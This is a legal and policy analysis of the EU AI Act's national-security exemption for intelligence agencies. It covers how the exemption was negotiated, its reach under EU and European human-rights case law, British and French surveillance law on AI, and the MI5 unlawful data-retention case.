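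Competition is a strong argument against slow approvals, but a weak one against keeping logs, which takes little effort, or against testing, since an agency gains nothing from a translation model that gets the meaning wrong. The police rule for urgent cases shows how a law can allow for quick action.

The same argument would also count against requiring warrants, since Russian agencies face no truly independent judge, but few of its supporters want to abolish warrants. And agencies use some of their AI on their own citizens or on ordinary people abroad, which a rival's willingness to spy on everyone does not justify.

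### Governments at the negotiating table

National governments make EU law jointly with the European Parliament through the Council, where their ministers and ambassadors meet, so the states that run the intelligence agencies negotiated the limits on them. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed a narrower exemption, covering only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, added national security in a compromise text. ECNL and seven other organisations proposed replacing this blanket exclusion with one that states would have to justify as strictly necessary and proportionate, but the final Act contains no such condition.

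France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. The Council settled its position, including the exemption, the same day. Agence Europe, an EU news service, attributed the exemption to the will of "a number of Member States". Ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December, according to European Sources Online.

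Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. Together these nine countries have more than 40 per cent of the EU's population. Four or more countries with over 35 per cent of the population can block a law in the Council, so the group could have stopped the AI Act if all nine had voted against it.

The Parliament's negotiators opposed the exemption and lost, in what one Parliament source called "one of the toughest" battles. The last round of talks ran from 6 December 2023 until a deal on 9 December. An official who took part remembered being exhausted when the talks reached the banned practices at six in the morning. Spain, which held the Council presidency, wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections. Haste may explain some of the Act's unclear wording, but it doesn't explain the exemption, which had been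 in the Council's drafts for two years.

The police lobbied as well. The European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, said in a document obtained by Statewatch that its efforts had "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the duty to publish which AI systems the police use. The board had an interest in exaggerating its influence. Still, the closed register seems to have come at least partly from a campaign for less transparency, even though it is good evidence that regulation and secrecy are compatible.

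The minutes are strong evidence of what France asked for but weaker evidence of why, and the French government did not respond to the journalists' request for comment. Slovenia's text had contained the exemption a year earlier, so France did not invent it. But France's position was not limited to AI. Investigate Europe reported that France, Italy and Greece were among seven governments that wanted the European Media Freedom Act to permit spyware against journalists where national security required it.

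Lawmakers may also accept a large exemption as a compromise, because a law with one may be better than no law. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the Council had weakened the bans on surveillance in the EU's AI Act, but said that without the Act "we would have no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable", according to Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space*. That is a good reason to vote for the Act despite the exemption, but it doesn't justify the exemption itself.

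### Which reasons support a full exemption?

Only two of the reasons can support a full exemption. The EU's limited legal competence may justify keeping intelligence agencies out of an EU law, but it gives a national parliament no reason to leave them without AI duties. Specialised surveillance law justifies a full exemption from a general AI law if the surveillance law contains equivalent duties, and lawmakers would have to check that it does.

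Secrecy, the poor fit with product law and competition from rivals justify adapting the rules for intelligence agencies, but not a full exemption. An agency could register its systems with a cleared national inspector instead of publicly, be excused from rules written for sellers, and act before getting approval in an emergency. Bargaining explains why the EU's exemption is so broad but does not justify it.

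The reasons for the exemption may be stronger together than separately. Adapting the AI Act for secrecy, speed and the absence of a market would probably leave so little of it that a separate law for intelligence agencies would be simpler. Such a law could serve just as well, but the EU's exemption has applied since February 2025 without requiring any member state to pass one.

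## How far does the European Union's exemption reach, and who decides?

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts national-security work, whoever does it, but not everything an intelligence agency does. How far the exemption reaches therefore depends on what counts as national security and who can overrule a government that stretches the term. The Act does not define national security. The EU Court of Justice has defined it in cases about phone and internet records, but has not yet ruled on Article 2(3).

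### The wording

A strict reading of "exclusively" in Article 2 could keep a dual-use system under the Act for every user, but Recital 24 suggests judging each use separately. The article's wording, as amended in 2026, supports the recital because it exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take the same view, but they are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

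The Act regulates an AI system at three stages, and the system's purpose can differ at each. Placing a system on the market means offering it in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use a system built in-house. The third stage is any later use. The "provider", usually the developer, is responsible for how it offers and supplies the system, and the "deployer", the organisation that runs the system, is responsible for how it uses it. A company has no duties under the Act for a product it sells only to intelligence agencies for national security work.

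A system's purpose can also change later. Suppose an intelligence agency builds software to spot suspicious vehicles near military bases and then lends it to a city for traffic management. Under Recital 24 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the software falls within the Act even if the loan is temporary. The city must make sure that the software complies and, the European Commission adds, must verify this before using it. That may be difficult if the agency will not hand over the technical documentation. By contrast, an agency that takes over the city's own traffic software for national security can start using it without any check under the Act.

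### One face-recognition system, four users

A hypothetical company sells software that compares faces in live video with a list of wanted people. An intelligence agency, a police force and a border guard service buy it, and the company also runs it for a football club.

The Act does not apply when the intelligence agency uses cameras to look for foreign spies in a city street, whether its own staff or a contractor operates them. The European Commission gives almost the same case as an example. The agency still has to follow national surveillance law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act may apply if the agency is investigating a crime for prosecution, as some European intelligence agencies can. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the task, not the name of the body, so software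 for that part of the agency's work may count as high-risk. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

The police use the software in the same street to find a murder suspect. Since February 2025 the Act has banned real-time identification in public places for law enforcement, but police may still use it to find missing people or victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act, including murder. Even then they need a national law that permits the search, prior authorisation, and an assessment of how it affects fundamental rights. The rules for high-risk systems will add duties such as keeping logs and having trained staff supervise the software.

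Whether the ban applies to the border guards depends on where they use the software. It does not apply at a passport counter, because the European Commission does not regard a border crossing point as publicly accessible. The street leading to the crossing normally is publicly accessible, and so is a nearby forest. An airport's common areas are open to the public, but its passport control area is not. Where the ban does not apply, the Commission expects the software to count as high-risk, so testing and documentation requirements still apply. A gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in her own passport generally does not count as high-risk. If the guards are searching the queue for a spy on behalf of the intelligence agency, rather than controlling the border, the agency could argue that the search serves national security and falls outside the Act.

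The football club wants to keep out banned fans. The Act's ban on real-time identification covers only law enforcement, so it does not stop the club. EU data-protection law may well stop it, because that law tightly restricts the use of faces to identify people. The software still counts as high-risk, and the Commission's draft calls for an outside assessment of such biometric systems. The company has the provider's duties, while the club has the deployer's because it is responsible for the decision to use the cameras, even though the company's staff operate them.

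The company could build a separate version for intelligence agencies, and the Act would not apply to that version. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, predicts in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that suppliers to both markets will have to develop at least two types of system, but she doubts that building AI solely for national security to avoid the Act would be profitable. Suppliers do not strictly need two versions, because an agency can buy the one that complies. Whether a separate version is profitable probably depends on the size of the contract.

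An agency that buys the compliant version benefits from the testing behind it, but may not for years. The European Union's July 2026 amendment lets a company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The August 2030 deadline for public authorities still applies.

Counter-terrorism is the hardest case, because police forces and intelligence agencies both do it. Preventing an attack can hardly count as national security in every case, because the Act lists the prevention of terrorist attacks among the reasons for which police may use real-time identification. If such work always fell outside the Act, that exception would be pointless, and police could scan any street for suspected bombers without regard to the Act.

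In an example from the European Commission's draft, a police force uses AI to estimate the terrorist threat in a district of government buildings. The Commission concludes that the system is not high-risk, because it does not assess individuals, but it does not treat the system as outside the Act. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself just by saying that it is fighting terrorism. But an intelligence agency investigating the same threat is exempt, so when the two work together, someone has to decide whose purpose the software serves.

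### What the Court counts as national security

The EU Court of Justice decided two cases on national security on 6 October 2020. In one, Privacy International challenged British rules that made telecommunications companies pass records in bulk to the intelligence agencies. EU law still applied to Britain at the time. In the other, La Quadrature du Net and other groups challenged French and Belgian rules that made companies keep such records on all their customers. The records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

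The EU's Court of Justice rejected several governments' argument that EU law did not apply because national security is their own responsibility. EU law regulates how telecommunications companies handle data, so it covers a government's order that they keep the data or hand it over, even if the reason is national security. When a government's own staff intercept messages without requiring anything of the companies, the EU's rules on electronic communications do not apply, and people must rely mainly on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

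Once EU law applied, the British, French and Belgian rules were in doubt. Governments may not make companies keep or hand over everyone's records as a general practice, even for national security, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains. The Court made an exception for a government facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", which may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited period. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and give a binding decision, according to the extract in *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18*, published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

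The Court defines national security as protecting a state's essential functions and the most basic interests of its society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The European Commission notes that, under later rulings, it does not include road safety or the administration of justice.

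Public security also covers serious crime and disorder of a more ordinary kind. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that threats to national security differ from the general risk of disorder "by their nature and particular seriousness" and can therefore justify more intrusive measures.

Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to apply. An EU regulation on data flows describes public security in similar terms, as involving a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. On her reading, the remaining difference is largely one of time: a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas a risk to public security is general and permanent. A software company cannot know which kind its customer will face when using the product. A threat can also move from one category to the other without anyone being able to say exactly when.

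Whether data is stored for national security or for fighting crime can still determine whether the storage is lawful, as it did in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022). The two companies challenged a German law that made them keep customers' communications records for ten weeks and location data for four. Although the German court that referred the case thought the law protected the stored data well against abuse, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law forbids such blanket storage for fighting serious crime or preventing serious threats to public security, according to SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention*. The Court confirmed the exception for national security, but required "sufficiently concrete circumstances" behind the claimed threat. Earlier that year, in an Irish case arising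 from a murder conviction, it had refused to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security.

National judges decide how strictly to apply the threat test. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the country faced a sufficient threat and let general storage continue, with periodic reassessment. In *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, Marcin Rojszczak criticises the court's position as a distortion, but stresses that judges can still examine whether a government's appeal to national security is legitimate. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) report in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that France's parliamentary intelligence committee has since called foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". A lasting threat fits poorly with a test meant for temporary measures, but a government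 can keep renewing a measure as long as its courts accept the evidence.

The part of *La Quadrature du Net* closest to AI is its ruling on automated analysis. A 2015 French law allowed algorithms to scan communications records for signs of terrorism. The Court accepted such scanning of all users' data only during a serious threat of the kind described above, and only with effective independent review. The software's criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. A person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone because of it.

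Prabu and Wisniak, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), ask whether the Court's rulings about electronic communications extend to AI. The rulings must largely cover a model that scans records held by telecommunications companies, since the Court's reasoning does not depend on how the software works. They offer much less help with a model that analyses satellite images or reports from an agency's own informants.

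### Does the exemption conflict with these rulings?

Vogiatzoglou argues that *La Quadrature du Net* limits the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. Once a government places duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the government's actions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not make this distinction, because it exempts national-security work "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out. She regards the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, meaning the treaties and other rules of the same rank, which prevail over ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. On this view, the Court could refuse to apply the exemption to private companies.

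She also sees a pattern in how the wording came about. Member states put almost identical language into a draft regulation on electronic privacy in 2021, soon after losing in court. That regulation never became law, but the wording reappeared in the AI Act.

The counterargument is that the Court was interpreting older laws. The 2002 directive on electronic communications exempts state security activities, but it also regulates what companies do with their customers' data and sets conditions for national measures that restrict confidentiality. The Court separated government activity from company activity to reconcile those provisions. The AI Act is worded differently and expressly exempts private entities as well.

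The Court's reasoning in *Privacy International* supports this reply. The governments in that case relied on a 2006 judgment that had placed airlines' transfer of passenger data to the United States outside an earlier data-protection directive. The Court answered that the earlier directive had excluded state security in general terms, whoever processed the data, whereas the 2002 directive required a distinction between the state and companies. Article 2(3) resembles the earlier directive's general exclusion.

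The Court's interpretation of the treaties and of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above the AI Act, but its interpretation of a directive does not, and the distinction between governments and companies in the rulings came largely from the directive. The treaties also don't oblige the EU to place AI duties on an intelligence agency's contractors. The exemption will therefore probably survive, though the Court may well read it narrowly, as it generally does with security exceptions. The Commission's guidelines also stress a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

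A narrow reading of the exemption would probably concern what counts as national security. Prabu and Wisniak want litigants to go further and ask courts to apply the conditions from the telecommunications cases to Article 2(3). These include prior judicial authorisation, time limits and proof of a genuine threat. But the Court used them to decide whether a measure that fell under EU law was justified, whereas Article 2(3) determines whether the AI Act applies at all. An agency outside the Act has no breach of it to justify. The Commission's guidelines on the exemption adopt the Court's definition of national security but do not mention the threat test.

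Even if the exemption is valid, it does not remove the duties that the Court found in other laws. Article 2(7) of the AI Act says that the Act does not affect EU law on data protection or electronic privacy. If a government orders telecommunications companies to feed everyone's records into an AI system, the 2020 rulings still apply to the order.

Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that EU data-protection law applies whenever an agency's data originally came from a company or a police force. That would cover much intelligence work. But the 2020 cases concerned what governments made companies do, and it is less clear that EU law still applies once an agency holds the records and its own staff analyse them.

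### Who decides, and what remains untested

The body that uses an AI system decides first whether the exemption applies, and it need not announce its decision. A national market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, may disagree if it learns of the use. It can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, though each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

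Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office, which coordinates enforcement, said that countries may be stricter than the AI Act but not more relaxed. She acknowledged that national authorities would have "a tiny bit of margin in practice", according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. The margin may be larger for national security, because an authority that accepts a government's claim to the exemption has no reason to investigate further.

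There is no enforcement record to show how authorities will treat such claims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. In some countries, several authorities share responsibility for enforcement. Most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

People affected by a banned practice can also ask a national court for an injunction, although the Act gives them no express right to damages, according to *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The national court can then ask the EU Court of Justice what Article 2(3) means. A person has to know that a camera identified her to use this route, so it does little for someone whose face an intelligence agency matched in secret.

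The Commission can also take a government to the EU Court of Justice. ECNL and two civil-liberties groups have urged it to start proceedings against Hungary, which criminalised taking part in Pride events and used face recognition against protesters, according to Prabu and Wisniak. By February 2026 Hungary had not invoked the national-security exemption, so the case might be decided without testing the exemption. If Hungary did invoke it, a court would have to consider whether a Pride march could seriously destabilise the state.

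The Court has not yet decided whether the AI Act can validly exempt private contractors, or whether a government must show a concrete threat before relying on the exemption. It also has not said how "exclusively" applies to an operation with two purposes, such as a search for a terrorist cell that will end in a trial.

The Court has also not ruled on who must prove that the exemption applies. A 2008 procurement case suggests that the government must. Italy had been buying helicopters for the police and other services without open competition, and defended this partly on the ground that they might have military uses. The Court put the burden of proof on Italy and held that purchases of equipment with uncertain military use were subject to the ordinary purchasing rules. If it took the same approach to AI, an agency could not exempt a general-purpose tool merely because it might later be useful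 for counter-espionage.

### Security claims over welfare algorithms

Governments have invoked national security for software that has little to do with espionage. In 2017 Spain introduced BOSCO, a system that decides who receives help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish civil society organisation, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to give Civio access.

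In Serbia, a 2021 law introduced algorithms into the distribution of social benefits. Critics feared they would discriminate against vulnerable groups such as the Roma. After complaints, the equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm, and the government refused on national-security grounds.

Neither case involved the AI Act, since both systems predate it and Serbia is only a candidate for EU membership. Prabu and Wisniak, who describe the cases, see them as a sign of how member states might abuse Article 2(3). The cases are good evidence that governments will claim national security for systems with little connection to it, but weaker evidence that the claim would succeed under the Act. Both disputes were about access to an algorithm, and software that allocates benefits could hardly serve national security "exclusively".

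The Spanish case also shows that judges can reject a security claim, but the case took seven years, and Civio knew from the start which system it wanted to examine. Someone challenging an intelligence agency's software would first have to discover that it exists.

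## Which other laws bind European agencies when they use AI?

The European Convention on Human Rights has the widest reach of the laws that still bind an intelligence agency exempt from the EU's AI Act. It binds all 46 Council of Europe states, including Britain, and has no general exclusion for national security. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them for national security, but only under a law and as far as is necessary and proportionate.

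### The Convention's rules for bulk interception

The leading case on mass surveillance is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided on 25 May 2021. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged Britain's tapping of internet cables, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. On the same day, the court decided *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, a challenge to similar Swedish powers. Such bulk interception covers the private communications of perhaps millions of people, according to *Bulk Surveillance* (Ní Loideáin, 2021).

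The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk. Milford, a barrister who later represented the British government in surveillance litigation, explained (2021) that states have wide discretion over the type of interception, but less over its safeguards. The court assesses the safeguards against eight criteria and then judges the system as a whole. The criteria cover the grounds for interception, whose messages an agency may intercept, who authorises the interception, how analysts select and use the material, how it is shared, how it is stored and deleted, how interception is supervised, and how it is reviewed afterwards.

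The safeguards become stricter as the agency learns more about particular people. A body independent of the government must approve the purpose and scope of the interception before it begins. The agency then uses selectors, search terms such as an email address or phone number, to search what it has gathered. The approving body need not see every selector, but it must at least know which categories of selector the agency will use. If a selector belongs to an identifiable person, the agency must record why it needs that selector, and someone inside the agency must check the reason before the search.

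The need for safeguards is greatest when analysts read the results. Further rules cover how long the agency may keep the material and what it must consider before giving it to a foreign partner. An independent supervisor must be able to use detailed records to check every stage. People who suspect that an agency has intercepted their messages must have access to a review body that can issue binding orders, for example to destroy material obtained or kept unlawfully.

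The old British system failed because a minister, not an independent body, authorised interception, warrant applications left out the categories of selectors, and nobody checked selectors linked to individuals before they were used. Voorhoof (2021) reported in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that the system also violated freedom of expression, since it protected journalists' confidential material too weakly. Sweden had a court that approved interception in advance, but it still lost, mainly because its agency did not have to consider people's privacy before sending material abroad and because its after-the-fact review was ineffective.

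### What the judges left open about automated analysis

The judges knew that computers do most of the initial searching, and they held that Article 8 applies to that stage too, so the judgment treats machine reading as at least some intrusion. They also recognised that records of who contacted whom can reveal someone's social network, movements and browsing habits when an agency analyses them in bulk.

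But several of the safeguards depend on selectors, and an AI search may not use any. For example, a search for everyone who behaves like twenty known couriers produces a list of new names, even though nobody entered those people's addresses. The general duty to act proportionately would still apply. But the judges did not decide whether anyone must check such a search beforehand, or whether the check should come before the model runs or before an analyst sees the names. They also set no requirements for error rates, bias tests or the data that an agency may use to train a model.

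*Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary published on a University of London blog, criticised the court for no longer treating access to stored data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. This could matter for AI because an agency can repeatedly run new models over old data. If each run counted as a new interference, the agency would clearly need a new justification each time. Under the court's approach, each run is part of one process, although the agency must still assess necessity and proportionality at each stage.

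An agency may also receive material that an ally has already analysed. Most of the judges found Britain's rules for such material adequate, but four disagreed in a *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* by Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021) about intercepted material that Britain had asked foreign agencies to provide. The majority did require safeguards for how an agency examines, stores and passes on what it receives. These safeguards don't give the British supervisor access to the foreign model that chose the names.

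The court went further on AI in a police case, *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Moscow police had identified and arrested a man who staged a solo protest on the metro. The judges accepted that the police had used face recognition, although he could not prove it directly, and held that such technology requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. An intelligence agency that uses face recognition can expect the court to apply the same basic test, though the agency will have stronger arguments for secrecy.

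The Strasbourg court is slow: the first application in *Big Brother Watch* dates from 2013, and Britain had replaced the statute in question by the time of the final judgment. The new statute introduced independent approval of warrants, partly because of political pressure after Snowden's disclosures. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), the court held that Britain must answer under the Convention for interception in Britain even if the people affected live abroad.

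### Data-protection and equality law in Britain

Britain has no general AI law, so its agencies need no exemption from one. Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies specifically to MI5, the domestic security service, and to MI6 and GCHQ. On paper, it contains several rules that matter for AI. An agency must process personal data fairly, keep it accurate and hold it no longer than necessary. It may make a fully automated decision that significantly affects someone only in limited circumstances, such as when another law authorises it. When an agency applies the results of data processing to a person, that person can ask for the reasoning behind the processing.

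Most of these rules stop applying when an exemption is necessary to safeguard national security. The exemption can remove the rights of the people affected, most of the data-protection principles and the enforcement powers of the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator. Agencies must still have a lawful basis for processing data and keep it secure. An agency that trains a model on personal data therefore always needs legal authority, but it may not have to tell anyone how the model works.

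A minister can sign a certificate stating that the exemption is necessary. The certificate counts as conclusive evidence and can describe the data in general terms, including data that the agency has not yet collected. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. In 2001, under an earlier act, a tribunal heard an appeal by the member of parliament Norman Baker and quashed a certificate that let MI5 refuse to tell any applicant whether it held a file on them. Unlike Baker, someone whom a model has ranked as suspicious without their knowledge has no specific refusal to challenge.

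The ban on purely automated decisions also has little effect on intelligence work, with or without a certificate. If a model suggests a hundred names and an analyst approves them, a person has made the decision, however briefly she reviewed the names.

Equality law constrains Britain's intelligence agencies even less. The Equality Act 2010 forbids public bodies to discriminate in carrying out their functions, and requires them to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the second duty because the force had never properly checked whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The Act exempts MI5, MI6 and GCHQ by name from both duties, so it would not require them to make that check if they used the same software.

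The agencies remain subject to the Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect to the Convention in British law and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. An agency has to justify an intrusion under the Act and cannot simply declare the Act inapplicable. Privacy International listed human-rights law, alongside data-protection and equality law, among the safeguards from which agencies "can be exempted", but for human rights that wording is too strong as a general description. However, someone with a human-rights complaint about an agency must take it to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialised court that hears part of its evidence in secret.

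### The Investigatory Powers Act and public datasets

The most detailed British rules are in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister issues a warrant, for example for bulk interception, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. Both must consider whether less intrusive means would achieve the same aim. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner heads the Judicial Commissioners and inspects the agencies afterwards.

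The Act governs how agencies obtain, keep and examine data, but it does not require separate approval for an AI model. The duty to consider less intrusive means arises when someone decides on a warrant, so an agency that runs a new model on data it already holds may not have to consider them again until the warrant comes up for renewal. British interception law has also long concentrated its safeguards on the moment when a person reads, looks at or listens to material, and a model can process that material extensively before then.

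The Act has special rules for bulk personal datasets, which are collections of information about many people, such as a passport register, where most of the people are of no interest to the agency. A March 2015 report by parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee first revealed to the public that agencies held such datasets. Under the original rules an agency needed a warrant to keep and examine one, even if the data was freely available online.

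The Home Office considered this too burdensome for public data, particularly because agencies wanted such data to develop and train machine-learning tools. It proposed a lighter system for data in which people have a low or no expectation of privacy. According to Spyscape's *Spy AI*, Anderson had described what the agencies wanted as a quicker process of self-authorisation. Anderson (2023) endorsed the idea with conditions in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, insisting on a check before a dataset, or a class of datasets, entered the lighter system.

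Parliament adopted this approach in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. A Judicial Commissioner can approve a category of datasets, and the head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, can then authorise each dataset in that category without returning to the Commissioner. A Commissioner must still approve each dataset outside an approved category. The agency decides whether people have a low expectation of privacy by considering factors such as the nature of the data, whether they published it themselves and how widely it is already known.

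Published academic papers are an easy case. A large collection of public social-media posts is harder because each post may be harmless, but a model that processes all of them can estimate someone's politics or health. The statutory test concerns what the dataset contains when the agency acquires it. A judge could consider the likely analysis when approving a category, but the test does not expressly mention inference. The 2024 Act also created a warrant for examining a dataset that stays on someone else's computers, such as a company's. Both a minister and a judge must approve this warrant.

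### Are there really "few guardrails"?

In November 2026, Privacy International published its legal findings, concluding that the Investigatory Powers Act had not kept pace with AI and that its gaps could undermine people's rights. It recommended stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially automated decision-making. It also concluded that British agencies, and probably most others, use AI "with few guardrails or consequences", and suggested that the new tools may change surveillance as much as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s.

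The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies, also sees the danger but has so far relied on existing law. At an event in 2025, Brian Leveson, speaking as commissioner, said that AI was "transforming our public authorities". According to Computer Weekly's summary of the event, the case for oversight was that investigations could cover far more people than ever before. Leveson's panel of technical advisers has produced guidance on judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. Janjeva and colleagues had earlier worked on the same problem for British security agencies and police forces, and proposed considering factors such as the datasets a tool uses, the results it produces and how far people inspect those results.

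Anderson, whose review the government had commissioned, was willing to loosen the rules on public data but considered it essential that agencies work within strong ethical and oversight frameworks when they use AI with their investigatory powers. The government has maintained that the Act's general tests of necessity and proportionality are adequate for new technology.

A judge can ask what a model will do with the data and refuse a warrant if the answer is unsatisfactory. "Few guardrails" is therefore too sweeping for data that an agency collects under a warrant. It is much more accurate for the model itself, because no British statute requires an agency to test it for accuracy or bias, log its results or tell the commissioner that it exists. Guidance can recommend all of this, and agencies may well follow it, but the commissioner could hardly enforce it against an agency that did not, unless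 the agency had also broken a rule in the Act.

### MI5 and the data it should have deleted

The other half of Privacy International's claim concerns consequences. The best evidence comes from a case about ordinary data storage that Privacy International and the human-rights group Liberty brought against MI5 and the home secretary. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment, *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), sets out in unusual detail how MI5 broke the rules and who knew about it.

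MI5 kept intercepted and other data in a "technology environment", as the judgment calls it. The law required MI5 to review that data and delete whatever it no longer needed. MI5 never set up a proper system for this, and an internal paper compared parts of the environment to the "wild west". The tribunal found serious failings from late 2014, which lasted until April 2019 according to Reuters (2023).

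The commissioner then responsible for interception asked all the agencies about storage and deletion in 2013, and his successor inspected MI5 on 26 November 2014. The successor concluded that MI5 complied well with the law, although its serious failings began at about that time. By May 2016 MI5 knew of a "very high risk" that it was breaking the law, and it later accepted that it should have told the commissioner that year.

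In October 2018 MI5's board heard that the agency's systems were not handling data lawfully. A board paper warned that the commissioner might refuse further warrants. That month MI5 told the Home Office that there was no need to inform the commissioner, because an internal risk rating had moved from red to amber. MI5 briefed him in February 2019.

In March 2017 the home secretary also received a quarterly report of a red, or very high, risk that MI5 was not meeting its legal obligations, but nobody in the Home Office asked for details. Home secretaries went on signing warrants that depended on MI5 handling the data properly. The tribunal held that both MI5 and the home secretaries had acted unlawfully over these warrants, as Brick Court Chambers, a group of barristers, explained in *Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts MI5 and Home Secretaries unlawfully issued bulk surveillance* (2023).

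Liberty and Privacy International asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to quash the warrants and have the unlawfully held data destroyed. The tribunal refused both requests. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to obtain the material and had kept only a small proportion of it too long. It also found that working out which warrants were unlawful would take a huge search, and that the orders would be "very damaging to national security", for reasons it gave in a secret judgment. It awarded no compensation because it had no evidence that any individual had suffered harm. The remedy was the public judgment and a report to the prime minister.

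The finding about harm is weak, because people whose data MI5 kept in secret had no way of noticing. The tribunal's refusal to order destruction is easier to defend as proportionate, since destroying all the data would have removed useful intelligence along with the excess. But the Strasbourg court treats the power to order destruction as one sign of an effective review body, and the claimants argued that the tribunal weakened this safeguard by refusing to use it.

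The commissioner achieved more than the tribunal did. In April 2019 Sir Adrian Fulford, then the commissioner, ruled that MI5 had held data in an "undoubted unlawful manner". He put the agency under what amounted to special measures and warned that judges would probably refuse new warrants unless it could promise to handle the data lawfully. By October his inspectors found MI5's arrangements adequate, although deletion of the old data was still at an early stage. MI5 had carried on for over four years while nobody outside the agency understood the problem, but it changed course within months once the commissioner, who controlled its warrants, understood it.

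AI could make such a breach harder to find and harder to repair. Fulford could order inspections of a storage system only after MI5 chose to tell him about it. Once an agency has trained a model on data that it should have deleted, removing the data does not erase what the model learned from it. A tribunal that found it impractical to trace unlawful warrants would have even more reason to refuse to trace their effect on a model.

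The case also cast doubt on judgments from 2016 and 2018 about bulk data. Privacy International asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to reopen them because MI5 had breached its duty of candour, the obligation to be open with the court. A court that hears evidence in secret depends on that duty because the other side cannot check what the agency says.

### How France's detection algorithms work

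France directly regulates one kind of automated analysis, through the 2015 law on scanning communications records that the EU Court of Justice considered in *La Quadrature du Net*. The law lets agencies use algorithms to look for suspicious behaviour among people they have never heard of, whereas other French surveillance powers start from a particular person, whether or not that person has been identified. The National Commission for the Control of Intelligence Techniques (CNCTR), the independent body that reviews French surveillance, has called this an exception to the principle of targeted surveillance.

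A French agency might help design an algorithm to detect a pattern it has noticed in a terrorist network, whose members tend to call a certain set of numbers and then change phones. Under *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), the latest version of the rules, the prime minister must authorise the algorithm and its parameters. The full CNCTR gives an opinion first, within 30 days, or 45 if the algorithm reads web addresses. If the opinion is late, the algorithm cannot start until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled. The CNCTR's opinion is only advisory, but if the prime minister wants to go ahead against it, the same court must first give a binding ruling, and the government cannot plead urgency to avoid the wait.

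Only the *groupement interministériel de contrôle* (GIC), a separate unit in the prime minister's office, runs the algorithm, and the agency cannot see the data going in. The GIC must immediately destroy everything that does not trigger an alert. If there is an alert, the agency needs a second authorisation from the prime minister or a delegate, again after an opinion from the CNCTR, to learn the person's identity and receive the related data. It must then use and destroy that data within 60 days. The bar on pleading urgency does not apply to this second authorisation.

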